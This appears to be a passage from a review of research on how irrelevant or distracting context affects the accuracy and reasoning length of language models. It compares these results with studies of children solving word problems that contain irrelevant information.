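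The original comparison is noisier than it looks. The base test has 100 questions, and a model whose true accuracy is 80% can score anywhere from about 72 to 88 on such a test by luck. The 5,000 new questions help less than their number suggests, because a model tends to get many versions of one problem right or wrong together. Długosz and colleagues therefore fitted this equation separately for each model, where p is the chance of a right answer:

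log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × Variant + uₜ

Variant is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question, and uₜ accounts for the difficulty of template t. The coefficient β₁ measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. To estimate the uncertainty in β₁, they fitted the equation to each of 2,000 random resamples of the templates.

Accuracy was lower on the new versions for 19 of the 20 models, and it fell by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. Eight of the changes were statistically significant when tested individually, but in 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would usually look significant by chance. After a correction for this, only the change for Microsoft's phi-2, which fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

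They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the original questions, although the original paper said the range did not increase significantly. To test whether this mattered, they added a term for the total size of the numbers in a question (the sum of their base-10 logarithms) to the equation. With this term, the decline was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When they asked for a computer program instead of worked arithmetic, large numbers no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight, so part of these models' apparent failure to reason was difficulty doing arithmetic with larger numbers.

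The count of eight out of 20 is easy to overinterpret. With only 100 base questions, the test would often miss a true five-point decline in a single model, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of no decline. Declines in 19 of the 20 models suggest a small general effect. But all 20 answered the same questions, so if the new versions are slightly harder, every model's score would fall. That would be a much less interesting finding than an inability to reason. The models are also old and small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the rerun provides no evidence about current ones.

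The rerun does help with the rows of the original table that look like copies. Here are two of the pairs, with accuracies in percent:

| Model | Original paper | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 25.6 | 47.7 |
| Gemma-7b, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama3-8b | 74.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama3-8b, instruction-tuned | 74.6 | 69.9 |

A copying error would explain the discrepancies better than changes in the model files since the original study, which Długosz and colleagues consider the main cause. In both pairs, the base and instruction-tuned models have the same score in the original study. The rerun score is within 5 points of it for the instruction-tuned model but more than 20 points away for the base model.

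The copied rows affect an earlier re-analysis, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, November 2024), which used the published scores. It found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Copied rows probably account for two of these four results, Gemma-7b's decline and Llama3-8b's improvement.

Unlike the 2026 paper, the ICLR Blogposts analysis covers the no-op clauses. All 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original questions. Because models from one family tend to behave alike, the analysis also included a paired test on seven models, one per family, first with the largest models and then with the smallest. The two-sided p-value was 0.016 (2/2⁷) both times, the lowest this test can produce with seven models. This means that all seven did worse each time, which is too uniform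 a result for a few copied rows to overturn.

So the no-op drop is statistically significant, while most of the declines from changing names and numbers are not. But significance tests assume the answer key is correct, so they can show that models gave the expected answer less often without showing whether it was the only reasonable answer.

### Flips behind a steady average

Gibberish avoids the problem of ambiguity, since nobody would mistake "nwz grfogdm qzdk" for a hint. In a July 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues put strings like this before questions from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). They used up to 500 questions from each benchmark and ten different strings of 10,000 tokens each.

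They asked every question 20 times without the gibberish and twice with each of the ten strings, which makes 20 times with it. This gives an estimate of the chance of a right answer under each condition, whereas most of the earlier experiments recorded a single right or wrong. Let sᵢ₀ be the chance that a model gets question i right on its own, and sᵢⱼ the chance with string j in front. With M strings and N questions, the change for one question is:

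Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

The ordinary change in accuracy is the average of Δᵢ over all questions. Instability is the average of its size, regardless of direction:

instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

For worst-tail degradation, they put the questions in order from the largest loss to the largest gain, Δ₍₁₎ ≤ Δ₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ Δ₍N₎, and average the losses over the first m, where m is a tenth of N, rounded up:

worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) (Δ₍₁₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎)

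Suppose a test has only two questions, and the gibberish affects them in opposite directions:

| | Alone | With gibberish | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90% | 50% | −40 |
| Question 2 | 30% | 70% | +40 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Average accuracy is 60% both times, so the accuracy drop is zero. Instability is 40 points. A tenth of two questions rounds up to one, so worst-tail degradation is the loss on question 1, which is also 40 points.

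In the audited no-op test, gains on some problems can offset only a few losses on others. A model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain at most 5 points, so if its net loss is 2 points, it lost at most 7. On harder benchmarks, gains can offset far more losses.

Adding gibberish changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In one MMLU-Pro question, the task is to calculate 22 / 2 + 9. Without gibberish, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 started its response with 19, then worked through the sum, got 20 and switched to the right option. With gibberish before the question, it started with 19 and kept that answer. In another question, the task is to pick which of ten letters, all supposedly vowels, has no vertical axis of symmetry. The model chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without gibberish, but correctly chose E with it.

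Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify gpt-5.4's errors on the questions that changed most. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the new errors were miscalculations, and on SimpleQA 96% were false facts. The gibberish contains no arithmetic and no facts about football, so the models can't have copied these errors from it.

### Taking out the noise

Instability and worst-tail degradation would both be above zero even if the gibberish did nothing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, with or without the gibberish. Its accuracy over 20 runs with the gibberish and 20 runs without it will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average, by chance. Instability counts that difference as a change, and worst-tail degradation selects the questions where chance lowered accuracy the most.

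To estimate how much of the result was due to chance, the researchers simulated 1,000 experiments using only the runs without gibberish. In each, they drew one random group of answers to stand for the plain condition and others to stand for the gibberish condition, then calculated both measures. Any difference between the groups had to be due to chance, so they subtracted the average simulated result from the measured one. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the measured worst-tail degradation was 20.6 points and the simulated average was 10.6, about half of the raw figure, so the paper reports 10.0.

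They checked this with a second method, which uses half of the runs to pick the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure their losses. A question picked because of bad luck in the first half is no more likely than any other to be unlucky in the second. This method gave a higher figure than the subtraction in 31 of the 32 model-benchmark combinations, so the published numbers are, if anything, low. The intervals are wide, though. For gpt-5.5 on GPQA, the second method gives a worst-tail loss of 15.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 24.4.

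These are the largest values for each model on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points and with the noise subtracted from the last two columns:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| gpt-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
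| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Average accuracy changed by about 2 points or less in most cases, but the table has clear exceptions. DeepSeek's model lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Google's Flash-Lite surprisingly gained 8.5 points on GPQA with 10,000 tokens of nonsense in its context. The term "aggregate stability" fits most of these models, and it fits gpt-5.5 best.

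The models differ much more on the tenth of questions where each one's accuracy fell most. On GPQA, Mistral Large 3's chance of answering those questions correctly fell by 53.2 points on average. The loss for gpt-5.5 was never more than 12.2 points, or about one extra wrong answer in eight attempts at the affected questions. Newer models were not always steadier. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-5.4 lost 26.2 points on its worst tenth, while the older gpt-4.1 lost 19.7.

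Low values can be misleading here, as they were for Gemma2b in the no-op test. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had a worst-tail loss of only 5.4 points, but it got only 3.8% of the questions right to begin with. The SimpleQA comparison is fairer to gpt-5.5, which had the highest accuracy of the models compared and still had fairly low instability.

The instability measure also misses effects that cancel out. Each Δᵢ is an average over ten strings, so if one string helps with a question and another hurts, the two offset each other before the researchers take the absolute value. The figures therefore describe the effect of gibberish averaged across strings, and a particular string could have a larger effect.

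### Which text, how much of it, and which questions

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-5.4 with three kinds of more natural text: random real words and word fragments, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three made answers unstable. The earlier questions and answers caused the most instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, possibly because they look most like the task. Gibberish caused the largest worst-tail losses on MMLU-Pro but the smallest on SimpleQA, so a ranking of texts by harm on one benchmark may not hold on another.

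The different kinds of text partly affected the same questions. The correlation between the changes that two kinds of text produced was 0.37 on average for MMLU-Pro and 0.24 for SimpleQA. Sampling noise pushes such correlations down. In a similar test on Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, the researchers could read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated runs, and the average correlation was 0.70. For a given model, then, some questions are easier to upset than others, whatever the added text is. (Different models are upset by different questions, which matters for whether they share a common weakness.)

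Adding gibberish tended to change a model's performance more on questions it had answered inconsistently without gibberish, with a correlation of 0.21. Performance on these questions was about as likely to improve as to get worse. A developer could use this inconsistency to find answers that need a second look, but not to tell whether the gibberish had made them better or worse.

Ten tokens of gibberish were enough to make answers measurably unstable. For gpt-5.4, the worst-tail loss kept increasing as the text grew from 10 tokens to 10,000, while for gpt-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. For gpt-5.4, the changes at 10 and 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.59, but at 10 and 10,000 tokens it was only 0.08. A test with one added sentence may therefore not identify the questions that a long document would affect.

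After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This further training can improve a model's scores but make it less stable. In a multiple-choice test with 1,000 tokens of gibberish, it raised the accuracy of Google's gemma-4-12B from 58.5% to 78.5%, but also raised its worst-tail loss from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B gained only 1.3 points of accuracy, while its worst-tail loss rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points. One possible reason is that the further training makes models more decisive. If a model puts nearly all of its probability on one option, a small disturbance that changes its top choice can greatly change its chance of answering correctly. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

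Gibberish and the filtered no-op clauses, which plainly have nothing to do with the question, both take little off the average score of most recent models. In the gibberish tests, however, the models answered almost at once. The researchers turned reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level if it couldn't be turned off, and asked for an answer with a brief explanation. Working through the problem first ought to prevent mistakes like the one on 22 / 2 + 9, where gpt-5.4 named an option before doing the sum.

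## Experiments on whether longer reasoning protects a model

Longer reasoning could help a model ignore distractors by letting it check which facts the question needs, but each extra step could also introduce an irrelevant fact. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Zaremba and colleagues that more computation at answering time makes models more robust to adversarial attacks. It then presents tasks on which more reasoning makes models perform worse.

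Longer reasoning tends to raise scores on hard questions whether or not the prompt contains distractors, so a higher score with distractors doesn't by itself show protection. Let A₀(L) be a model's accuracy without distractors when it reasons for length L, and A₁(L) its accuracy with them. The harm at that length is

H(L) = A₀(L) − A₁(L)

and reasoning protects the model if H(L) shrinks as L grows. Few of the experiments measure both terms.

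### Counting two things

Gema and colleagues used questions that need almost no reasoning. One prompt begins with the statement that you have an apple and an orange and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Each prompt also has one to five distractors between the statement and the question, either statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code. In a version with a cat and a dog, one distractor gives a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148. They used 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

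In one set-up, the researchers set a reasoning budget. For most models, they stated a maximum number of reasoning tokens in the prompt, along with a keyword ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They compared average accuracy across budgets.

In the other set-up, they asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a budget and collected five answers to each question. They ranked the five by length, then compared the accuracy of all the shortest answers, all the second shortest, and so on. These are the results with probability statements, for three models from 2025:

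| Model | As the budget grew | From shortest to longest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% to 85–90% | a similar fall |
| DeepSeek R1 | no comparable fall | 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| OpenAI o3 | stable | a weak decline |

The results were different when the distractors were Python snippets. As the reasoning budget grew, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, R1's changed little, and o3's improved, although o3 was less accurate overall than with probability statements. o3's steadiness may come partly from its short reasoning on the probability questions, which gave distractors fewer chances to enter that reasoning.

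In their written reasoning, models often started with the distractors, reached the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. Gema and colleagues also saw models work through every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible for most exam questions but not for questions that contain distractors.

Another set of questions imitated famous puzzles. One says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and applied its mathematics. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, adding more distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. They attribute this to the extra text making the puzzle harder to recognise. The birthday statistic is itself irrelevant to the number of rooms, so the added distractors apparently weakened the effect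 of irrelevant context already in the question.

These tasks show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but the researchers designed them to find such cases, so they don't show how often it happens. On GSM-IC, a set of arithmetic problems that each contain one irrelevant sentence, the models stayed highly accurate as they reasoned for longer.

### What sorting by length can show

Suppose a researcher collects one answer to each of a thousand questions and sorts the answers by length. Accuracy will fall as length increases, even if the extra reasoning improved the model's chances on every question, because hard questions get longer answers and more wrong ones.

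Gema and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking answers to the same question, so every rank contains one answer to each question. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) use the same method in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* and point out that it controls for difficulty.

Finding that a model's shortest answers are more accurate than its longest doesn't establish that length caused the errors, since a model may write more because it has already gone wrong. In an invented example, a model recognizes in half of its attempts that the question is trivial, answers briefly and is always right. In the other half it takes up the distractors, writes a long answer and is right 20% of the time. Of five attempts, the shortest is a distracted one only if all five are, which has a 1 in 32 chance. The shortest answers are therefore right 97.5% of the time, and by the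 same calculation the longest are right 22.5% of the time. Doubling the length of every answer wouldn't change these accuracies, because the errors come from taking up the distractors.

R1's results with probability statements look rather like this. Its accuracy fell by 40 points from the shortest answers to the longest, but not when the researchers raised its budget. (The budgets may also have been too weak a lever. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the budget they asked for and the length they got.)

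The decline in Claude Opus 4 is better evidence because it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget. But they changed the wording of the prompt along with the length of the reasoning. Telling a model to "ultrathink" about a cat and a dog suggests that the question is harder than it looks, which could lead the model to reconsider the distractors.

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy when the prompt contains nothing irrelevant. Gema and colleagues report that R1 did worse with larger reasoning budgets on logic-grid puzzles of every size, and the largest puzzles contain no distracting clues. Their main counting questions always include at least one distractor, so they can be used to estimate A₁(L) but not A₀(L). Without distractors, a model would presumably count an apple and an orange correctly at any reasoning length, but nobody tested this.

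### Eleven datasets with realistic clutter

Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on a much wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from eleven datasets: three on answering from retrieved documents, three on mathematics, logic and science, three on what they call alignment, and two on using software tools to serve customers. Each question appears in four versions: alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history from real users, and with a hard negative. The hard negatives for the retrieval questions came with the datasets, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the others.

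Ordinary averages of the eleven published scores give a more moderate picture than the paper's headline drop of "up to 80%". Here are four of the larger models:

| Model | Alone | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |

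Models that reason at length still have large losses with hard negatives, of 16 to 23 points, so reasoning does not fully protect them from distraction.

The effect varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, where a model has to combine several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-0528 showed almost the reverse pattern, losing 7 points on MultihopRAG and 35 on the mathematics.

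Two of the alignment datasets contain questions about a model's self-awareness and its wish to survive, and the third, BBQ, tests for social bias. An unrelated chat lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's survival score from 84.4 to 53.7, while a hard negative barely changed it. Hard negatives lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's BBQ score from 93.0 to 33.7, but the model scored 100 on the other two datasets with the same kind of distractor. Lee and colleagues describe these drops as a form of misalignment. A lower BBQ score alone doesn't show that, because ordinary mistakes can lower it as well as prejudiced answers.

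Tool use suffered badly, with Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the retail tasks falling from 74.8 to 40.0 with an unrelated chat in its context and to 25.2 with a hard negative. The scoring exaggerates this drop relative to the other datasets, because a tool-use task counts only if the model succeeds on all of several attempts, while most of the other datasets give credit if any attempt succeeds.

Lee and colleagues also built agents, which plan in several steps and call tools such as a search engine. The agents beat the plain models on questions without distractors but did worse with every kind of distractor. This fits the pessimistic expectation, but the agents' searches also bring in more irrelevant text, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

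Lee and colleagues state in their abstract that more test-time computation leads to worse performance in noisy settings, and the title of the version listed by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, includes "How Test-Time Reasoning Fails". In the experiment behind this claim, they measured how similar each distractor was to its question and divided the pairs into five groups by similarity. Accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer from the least similar group to the most similar, but the experiment didn't vary the amount of reasoning.

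Similarity could cause both changes without the longer reasoning doing any harm, and the extra reasoning might even have prevented some errors. The most similar group probably also contains most of the hard negatives, so the trend may largely repeat the comparison between types of distractor. Longer distractors don't explain the longer answers, because output length had a weak negative correlation with distractor length.

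### Unrelated text that shortens reasoning

If distractors did their damage by prolonging reasoning, distracted models should write more. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that they often write much less. In one condition they put a long passage from Shakespeare's plays before each problem. These are the results on 400 problems of mathematical-olympiad difficulty:

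| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with plays | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens with plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

They also gave the models a second problem after an unrelated first one in the same conversation. This condition produced the paper's largest reduction in reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer tokens on graduate-level science questions, down from 12,927 to 3,334, but its accuracy fell by less than a point. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by about two thirds after the plays, and its accuracy fell by 21 points.

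Most of the lost reasoning was checking done after the model had reached a first answer. With the plays present, Qwen3-32B, one of three models examined more closely, used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer but wrote 36% less after that. It mentioned the plays only briefly, to dismiss them. In the counting tasks, by contrast, the models got stuck on the distractors.

To test whether the plays themselves were suppressing the checks, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue from the cut with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no Shakespeare and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of the plays. The word "wait" appeared in 11% of the continuations without the plays and 5% with them. Since the reasoning up to the cut was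 identical, neither the difficulty of the question nor an earlier mistake can explain these differences. The model also gave the same partial solutions its highest confidence rating far more often when the plays were present.

They then tested whether more checking would repair the damage. They took the reasoning that two models had produced with the plays in the prompt and added a sentence telling the model to wait and check everything again:

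| Model | With plays, no extra check | Extra check, plays kept | Extra check, plays removed | Never any plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

With the plays still in the prompt, the extra check helped Gemma solve about five more problems out of 400 and Qwen three more, which could easily be luck. Removing the plays before the check nearly restored Gemma's accuracy but not Qwen's. For Gemma at least, the irrelevant text seems to make checking less effective as well as less frequent.

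Rodionov and colleagues tested a prompt that asks for maximum effort both with and without the plays, which gives a rough estimate of H(L). Under this prompt, the harm from the plays shrank from 6.7 to 3.9 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 5.7 to 2.9 for Gemma, but grew from 9.8 to 12.1 for gpt-oss-120b. Length doesn't explain the pattern, because with the plays present, Qwen wrote slightly less under the new prompt and did better, while gpt-oss wrote 14% more and did worse.

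Training that restored the length of a model's reasoning didn't fully restore its accuracy either. After further training on cluttered prompts, the small model Olmo-3-7B reasoned at nearly its usual length when the prompt included 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%.

The clearest evidence that longer reasoning protects a model comes from the gibberish tests. Zhang and colleagues found that raising gpt-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation, but going from medium to high didn't reduce the worst-tail losses any further. Prompting gpt-4.1 to work step by step had a similar effect, cutting its worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. At high effort, gpt-5.4 made few of the calculation errors that gibberish had caused before, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem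 or applied the wrong rule.

### Models that read images

Another way to study reasoning is to compare a model with a version that developers have trained to reason at length. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, did this with models that answer questions about images. They edited 506 images to add something true and plausible but irrelevant to the question, and people checked every result. The last column is the share of its accuracy that each model kept, which is the normalised accuracy defined earlier:

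| Model | Plain image | Distractor added | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 92.1% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 90.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 88.1% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 85.6% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 85.2% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 95.3% |

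Each of the six reasoning versions kept less of its accuracy than its base model did. When Sun and colleagues degraded the same 506 images with blur, noise and similar effects, the reasoning versions kept about as much of their accuracy as their base models, or slightly more, so general fragility doesn't explain the larger loss.

The six results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, though. Five of the comparisons share one base model, Qwen2.5-VL, so if it happened to do well on these images, all five models compared with it would look worse. The gap for MMR1 amounts to about nine images, and MMR1 still got more questions right with distractors than the base model did. The comparisons also vary the models' training, not how long a given model reasons. Each version learned from different data, which could have made it more distractible regardless of how much it writes. OpenAI's GPT-5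 kept 95.6% of its accuracy and GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length, kept 90.2%, but the two differ in too many ways for this to test the effect of longer reasoning.

Bae and colleagues measured reasoning length in four small image-reading models, adding one to four distractors to the same pictures and diagrams. Objects or text drawn into the image lowered accuracy but hardly lengthened the reasoning. Irrelevant sentences in the written prompt lowered accuracy and also lengthened the reasoning, as in the counting tasks. A distractor can therefore lower accuracy without making a model reason for longer. It is less certain that the difference comes from placing distractors in the image rather than the prompt, because the text in the images consisted of handwritten formulas and the text in the prompts of full sentences about the diagram.

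### Where the studies conflict

Distractors lengthened reasoning in some studies and shortened it in others, and the kind of text probably explains most of the difference. Statements about the weight of the cat look like part of the problem, so a model has to work out whether to use them, whereas it can dismiss a scene from Shakespeare in one sentence. This account fits the results for the five groups in NoisyBench, where reasoning grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question. It doesn't explain why the plays also suppress checking, and Rodionov and colleagues offer no mechanism for that.

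The results also differ on whether reasoning helps, and the difficulty of the question matters. Models could already count two fruits without reasoning, so more reasoning could only make their answers worse. Olympiad problems need long reasoning, and Rodionov and colleagues found that the plays hurt performance most on the medium and hard ones. The multiple-choice questions in the gibberish tests fall between these in difficulty. A few lines of working can correct a hasty calculation, which would explain why the first increase in reasoning effort helped gpt-5.4 much more than the last.

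Hard negatives harm performance the most in NoisyBench, and the effect of longer reasoning is least clear for them. Lee and colleagues ran the models with adjustable reasoning effort only at the high setting. Running the same questions at several settings, with and without the hard negatives, would measure H(L) directly. Longer reasoning could help or hurt, because a model needs some reasoning to recognize that a near-miss document doesn't answer the question, but that reasoning could also lead it to justify using the document.

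## The same kinds of test given to people and to models

People also make mistakes when a problem contains irrelevant information. When they introduced GSM-IC, Shi and colleagues cited psychological studies from 1979 to 2002 in which such information lowered the accuracy of some children and even some adults. If people and models fail on the same material in the same way, the weakness may come from the problems themselves, or from patterns that models learned from human writing, rather than from anything unique to language models. But people and models are hard to compare because the studies mostly gave them different tasks or changed the task for the models.

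### Children and word problems

The 1979 study, by Hoyer and colleagues, is about adults of different ages. Older adults tend to be more easily distracted than younger ones, especially when they can't predict where the relevant information will appear. Shi and colleagues also name two other studies, which tested schoolchildren on arithmetic.

Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999), in *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information*, followed 33 Italian children from the age of about nine and a half to the end of the next school year. Fifteen were poor at solving word problems and 18 were good at it. The researchers picked them from 300 children so that the two groups had similar vocabulary scores. The good solvers still read somewhat better, but the differences in memory between the groups remained after adjusting for reading ability.

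One test measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The children heard sentences such as "The cow has four legs and one tail", judged whether each was true, and then had to recall only the last word of each. Good solvers recalled an average of 13.2 of these words and poor solvers 10.5. Poor solvers also recalled 3.6 words from elsewhere in the sentences, against 1.1 for good solvers. Both groups therefore recalled about 14 words in total, but more of the poor solvers' words were ones they should have left out.

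Next, the researchers read out 12 word problems and asked the children to recall the relevant information, then solve the problems on paper. In one problem, four good friends go to a pizzeria, where each has a pizza for 8,500 lire and a drink for 2,500. The children had to work out the bill and the change from 50,000 lire. The prices are relevant, but the pizzeria and the friendship are not. Some months later, the children underlined the necessary parts of six new problems that they had in front of them.

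| | Poor solvers | Good solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant details recalled | 30.1 | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant details recalled | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Problems solved, out of 12 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Relevant parts underlined | 95% | 99% |
| Irrelevant parts underlined | 31% | 21% |

Passolunghi and colleagues conclude that poor solvers can identify irrelevant information but have trouble keeping it out of memory. The underlining results support this less strongly than they appear to, because although the gap between 31% and 21% was not statistically significant, the test included so few children that it could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also mention that the relevant facts may instead be less active in the poor solvers' memory and therefore harder to tell from the rest. *Working memory and cognitive abilities in children with specific difficulties* (2000) also reports more intrusions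 of irrelevant material among poor problem solvers.

The 1999 study links children's ability to solve word problems with control over what stays in memory. The irrelevant details were ordinary parts of the stories, and the children never solved the same problems without them, so the study did not measure an accuracy drop or show that an added sentence makes a child fail.

Marzocchi, Lucangeli and colleagues (2002), in *The disturbing effect of irrelevant information on arithmetic problem solving*, came closer to the design of GSM-IC. They compared 20 children whose teachers rated them as inattentive with 20 others matched for IQ, gender and schooling. Of the 12 problems, four contained only necessary information and eight added irrelevant information at the beginning or the end. The two groups did equally well on the problems without irrelevant information. On the others, the inattentive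 children were worse at choosing the right procedure, regardless of where the irrelevant information appeared.

This is a comparison between two accuracy drops:

(A₀ − A₁ for inattentive children) − (A₀ − A₁ for the other children)

Both groups had about the same accuracy on plain problems (A₀), so a general weakness at arithmetic can't easily explain why one group lost more accuracy on the altered ones. But each child was given only four plain problems, so a small difference in arithmetic ability could have gone unnoticed. The same design would suit language models. Comparing two models that score equally on plain problems but differently on altered ones would give much better evidence of a difference in distractibility than comparing a strong model with a weak one.

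*Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance* found that the position of the irrelevant information did matter for 140 third- and fifth-graders at risk of difficulties with mathematics. The effect remained after the analysis controlled for arithmetic skill, nonverbal reasoning, language comprehension, working memory and grade. The two results can both be right, because the studies tested different children, selected for different reasons.

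Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs (2016), in *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems*, used a much larger sample, 701 second-graders. In the autumn they measured the children's arithmetic, word-problem skill, language, working memory and processing speed, and in the spring they tested them on word problems with and without irrelevant information. Some of the autumn measures, including initial skill, predicted success on both kinds of problem. A child who is weak at ordinary word problems will therefore tend to be weak at those with irrelevant information too.

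### The captain's age

In a well-known trick question, pupils are told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and are asked how old the captain is. The problem gives no information about his age, but many pupils add the two numbers and answer 36. Researchers at a French institute for mathematics teaching studied this behaviour in the early 1980s. The Colorado Department of Education's guidance on word problems cites a 2013 video in which the mathematics educator Robert Kaplinsky reproduced one of their results.

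The guidance attributes pupils' difficulties to a "suspension of sense-making", in which they look for simple arithmetic that yields an answer, whether or not it makes sense. A common explanation is that they have learned that school problems almost always have an answer, and that finding it almost always requires every number in the text. A pupil may know that the number of sheep doesn't determine anyone's age and still answer 36, because the teacher asked for a number.

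Language models learn from text that includes many school problems, so they could acquire the same expectation that every number has a use. That might be why o3 gave answers to some nonsensical word problems. If this expectation is the trouble, then in problems that do have an answer, extra numbers, but not extra words, should cause errors.

The children's results only partly agree with this. In a second experiment, Marzocchi and colleagues gave 19 inattentive children and 18 others six problems with irrelevant numbers and six with irrelevant verbal information. The inattentive children made more procedural errors with both kinds, but the verbal information disturbed them more, which an expectation about numbers can't explain. The researchers suggest that these children have trouble suppressing irrelevant information, particularly when it is rich in meaning.

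Other children do fit the prediction. In *Selective Effect of Inhibition of Literal or Numerical Irrelevant Information*, Fiorillo, Marzocchi and Passolunghi (2005) compared children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), children with an arithmetic learning disorder, and children achieving at normal levels. Irrelevant verbal information harmed problem solving more in the children with ADHD, and irrelevant numbers did so in those with the arithmetic disorder. They propose that the verbal information overloads memory, while an extra number may prompt a wrong calculation.

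Judged by a count of wrong answers, both groups would have looked distractible, but different things distracted them, possibly for different reasons. A test with only one kind of distractor would therefore have ranked the groups differently from a test with only the other. Tests of models carry the same risk. For models, the audited no-op test is already evidence against the simplest form of the expectation about numbers.

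### Conflicting words and arrows

Psychologists also study distraction with tasks that need no arithmetic. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word, such as "red", printed in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. They are so practised at reading that the word makes this harder. In the flanker task, they respond to the symbol in the middle of a row and ignore its neighbours, or flankers, which may call for the opposite response.

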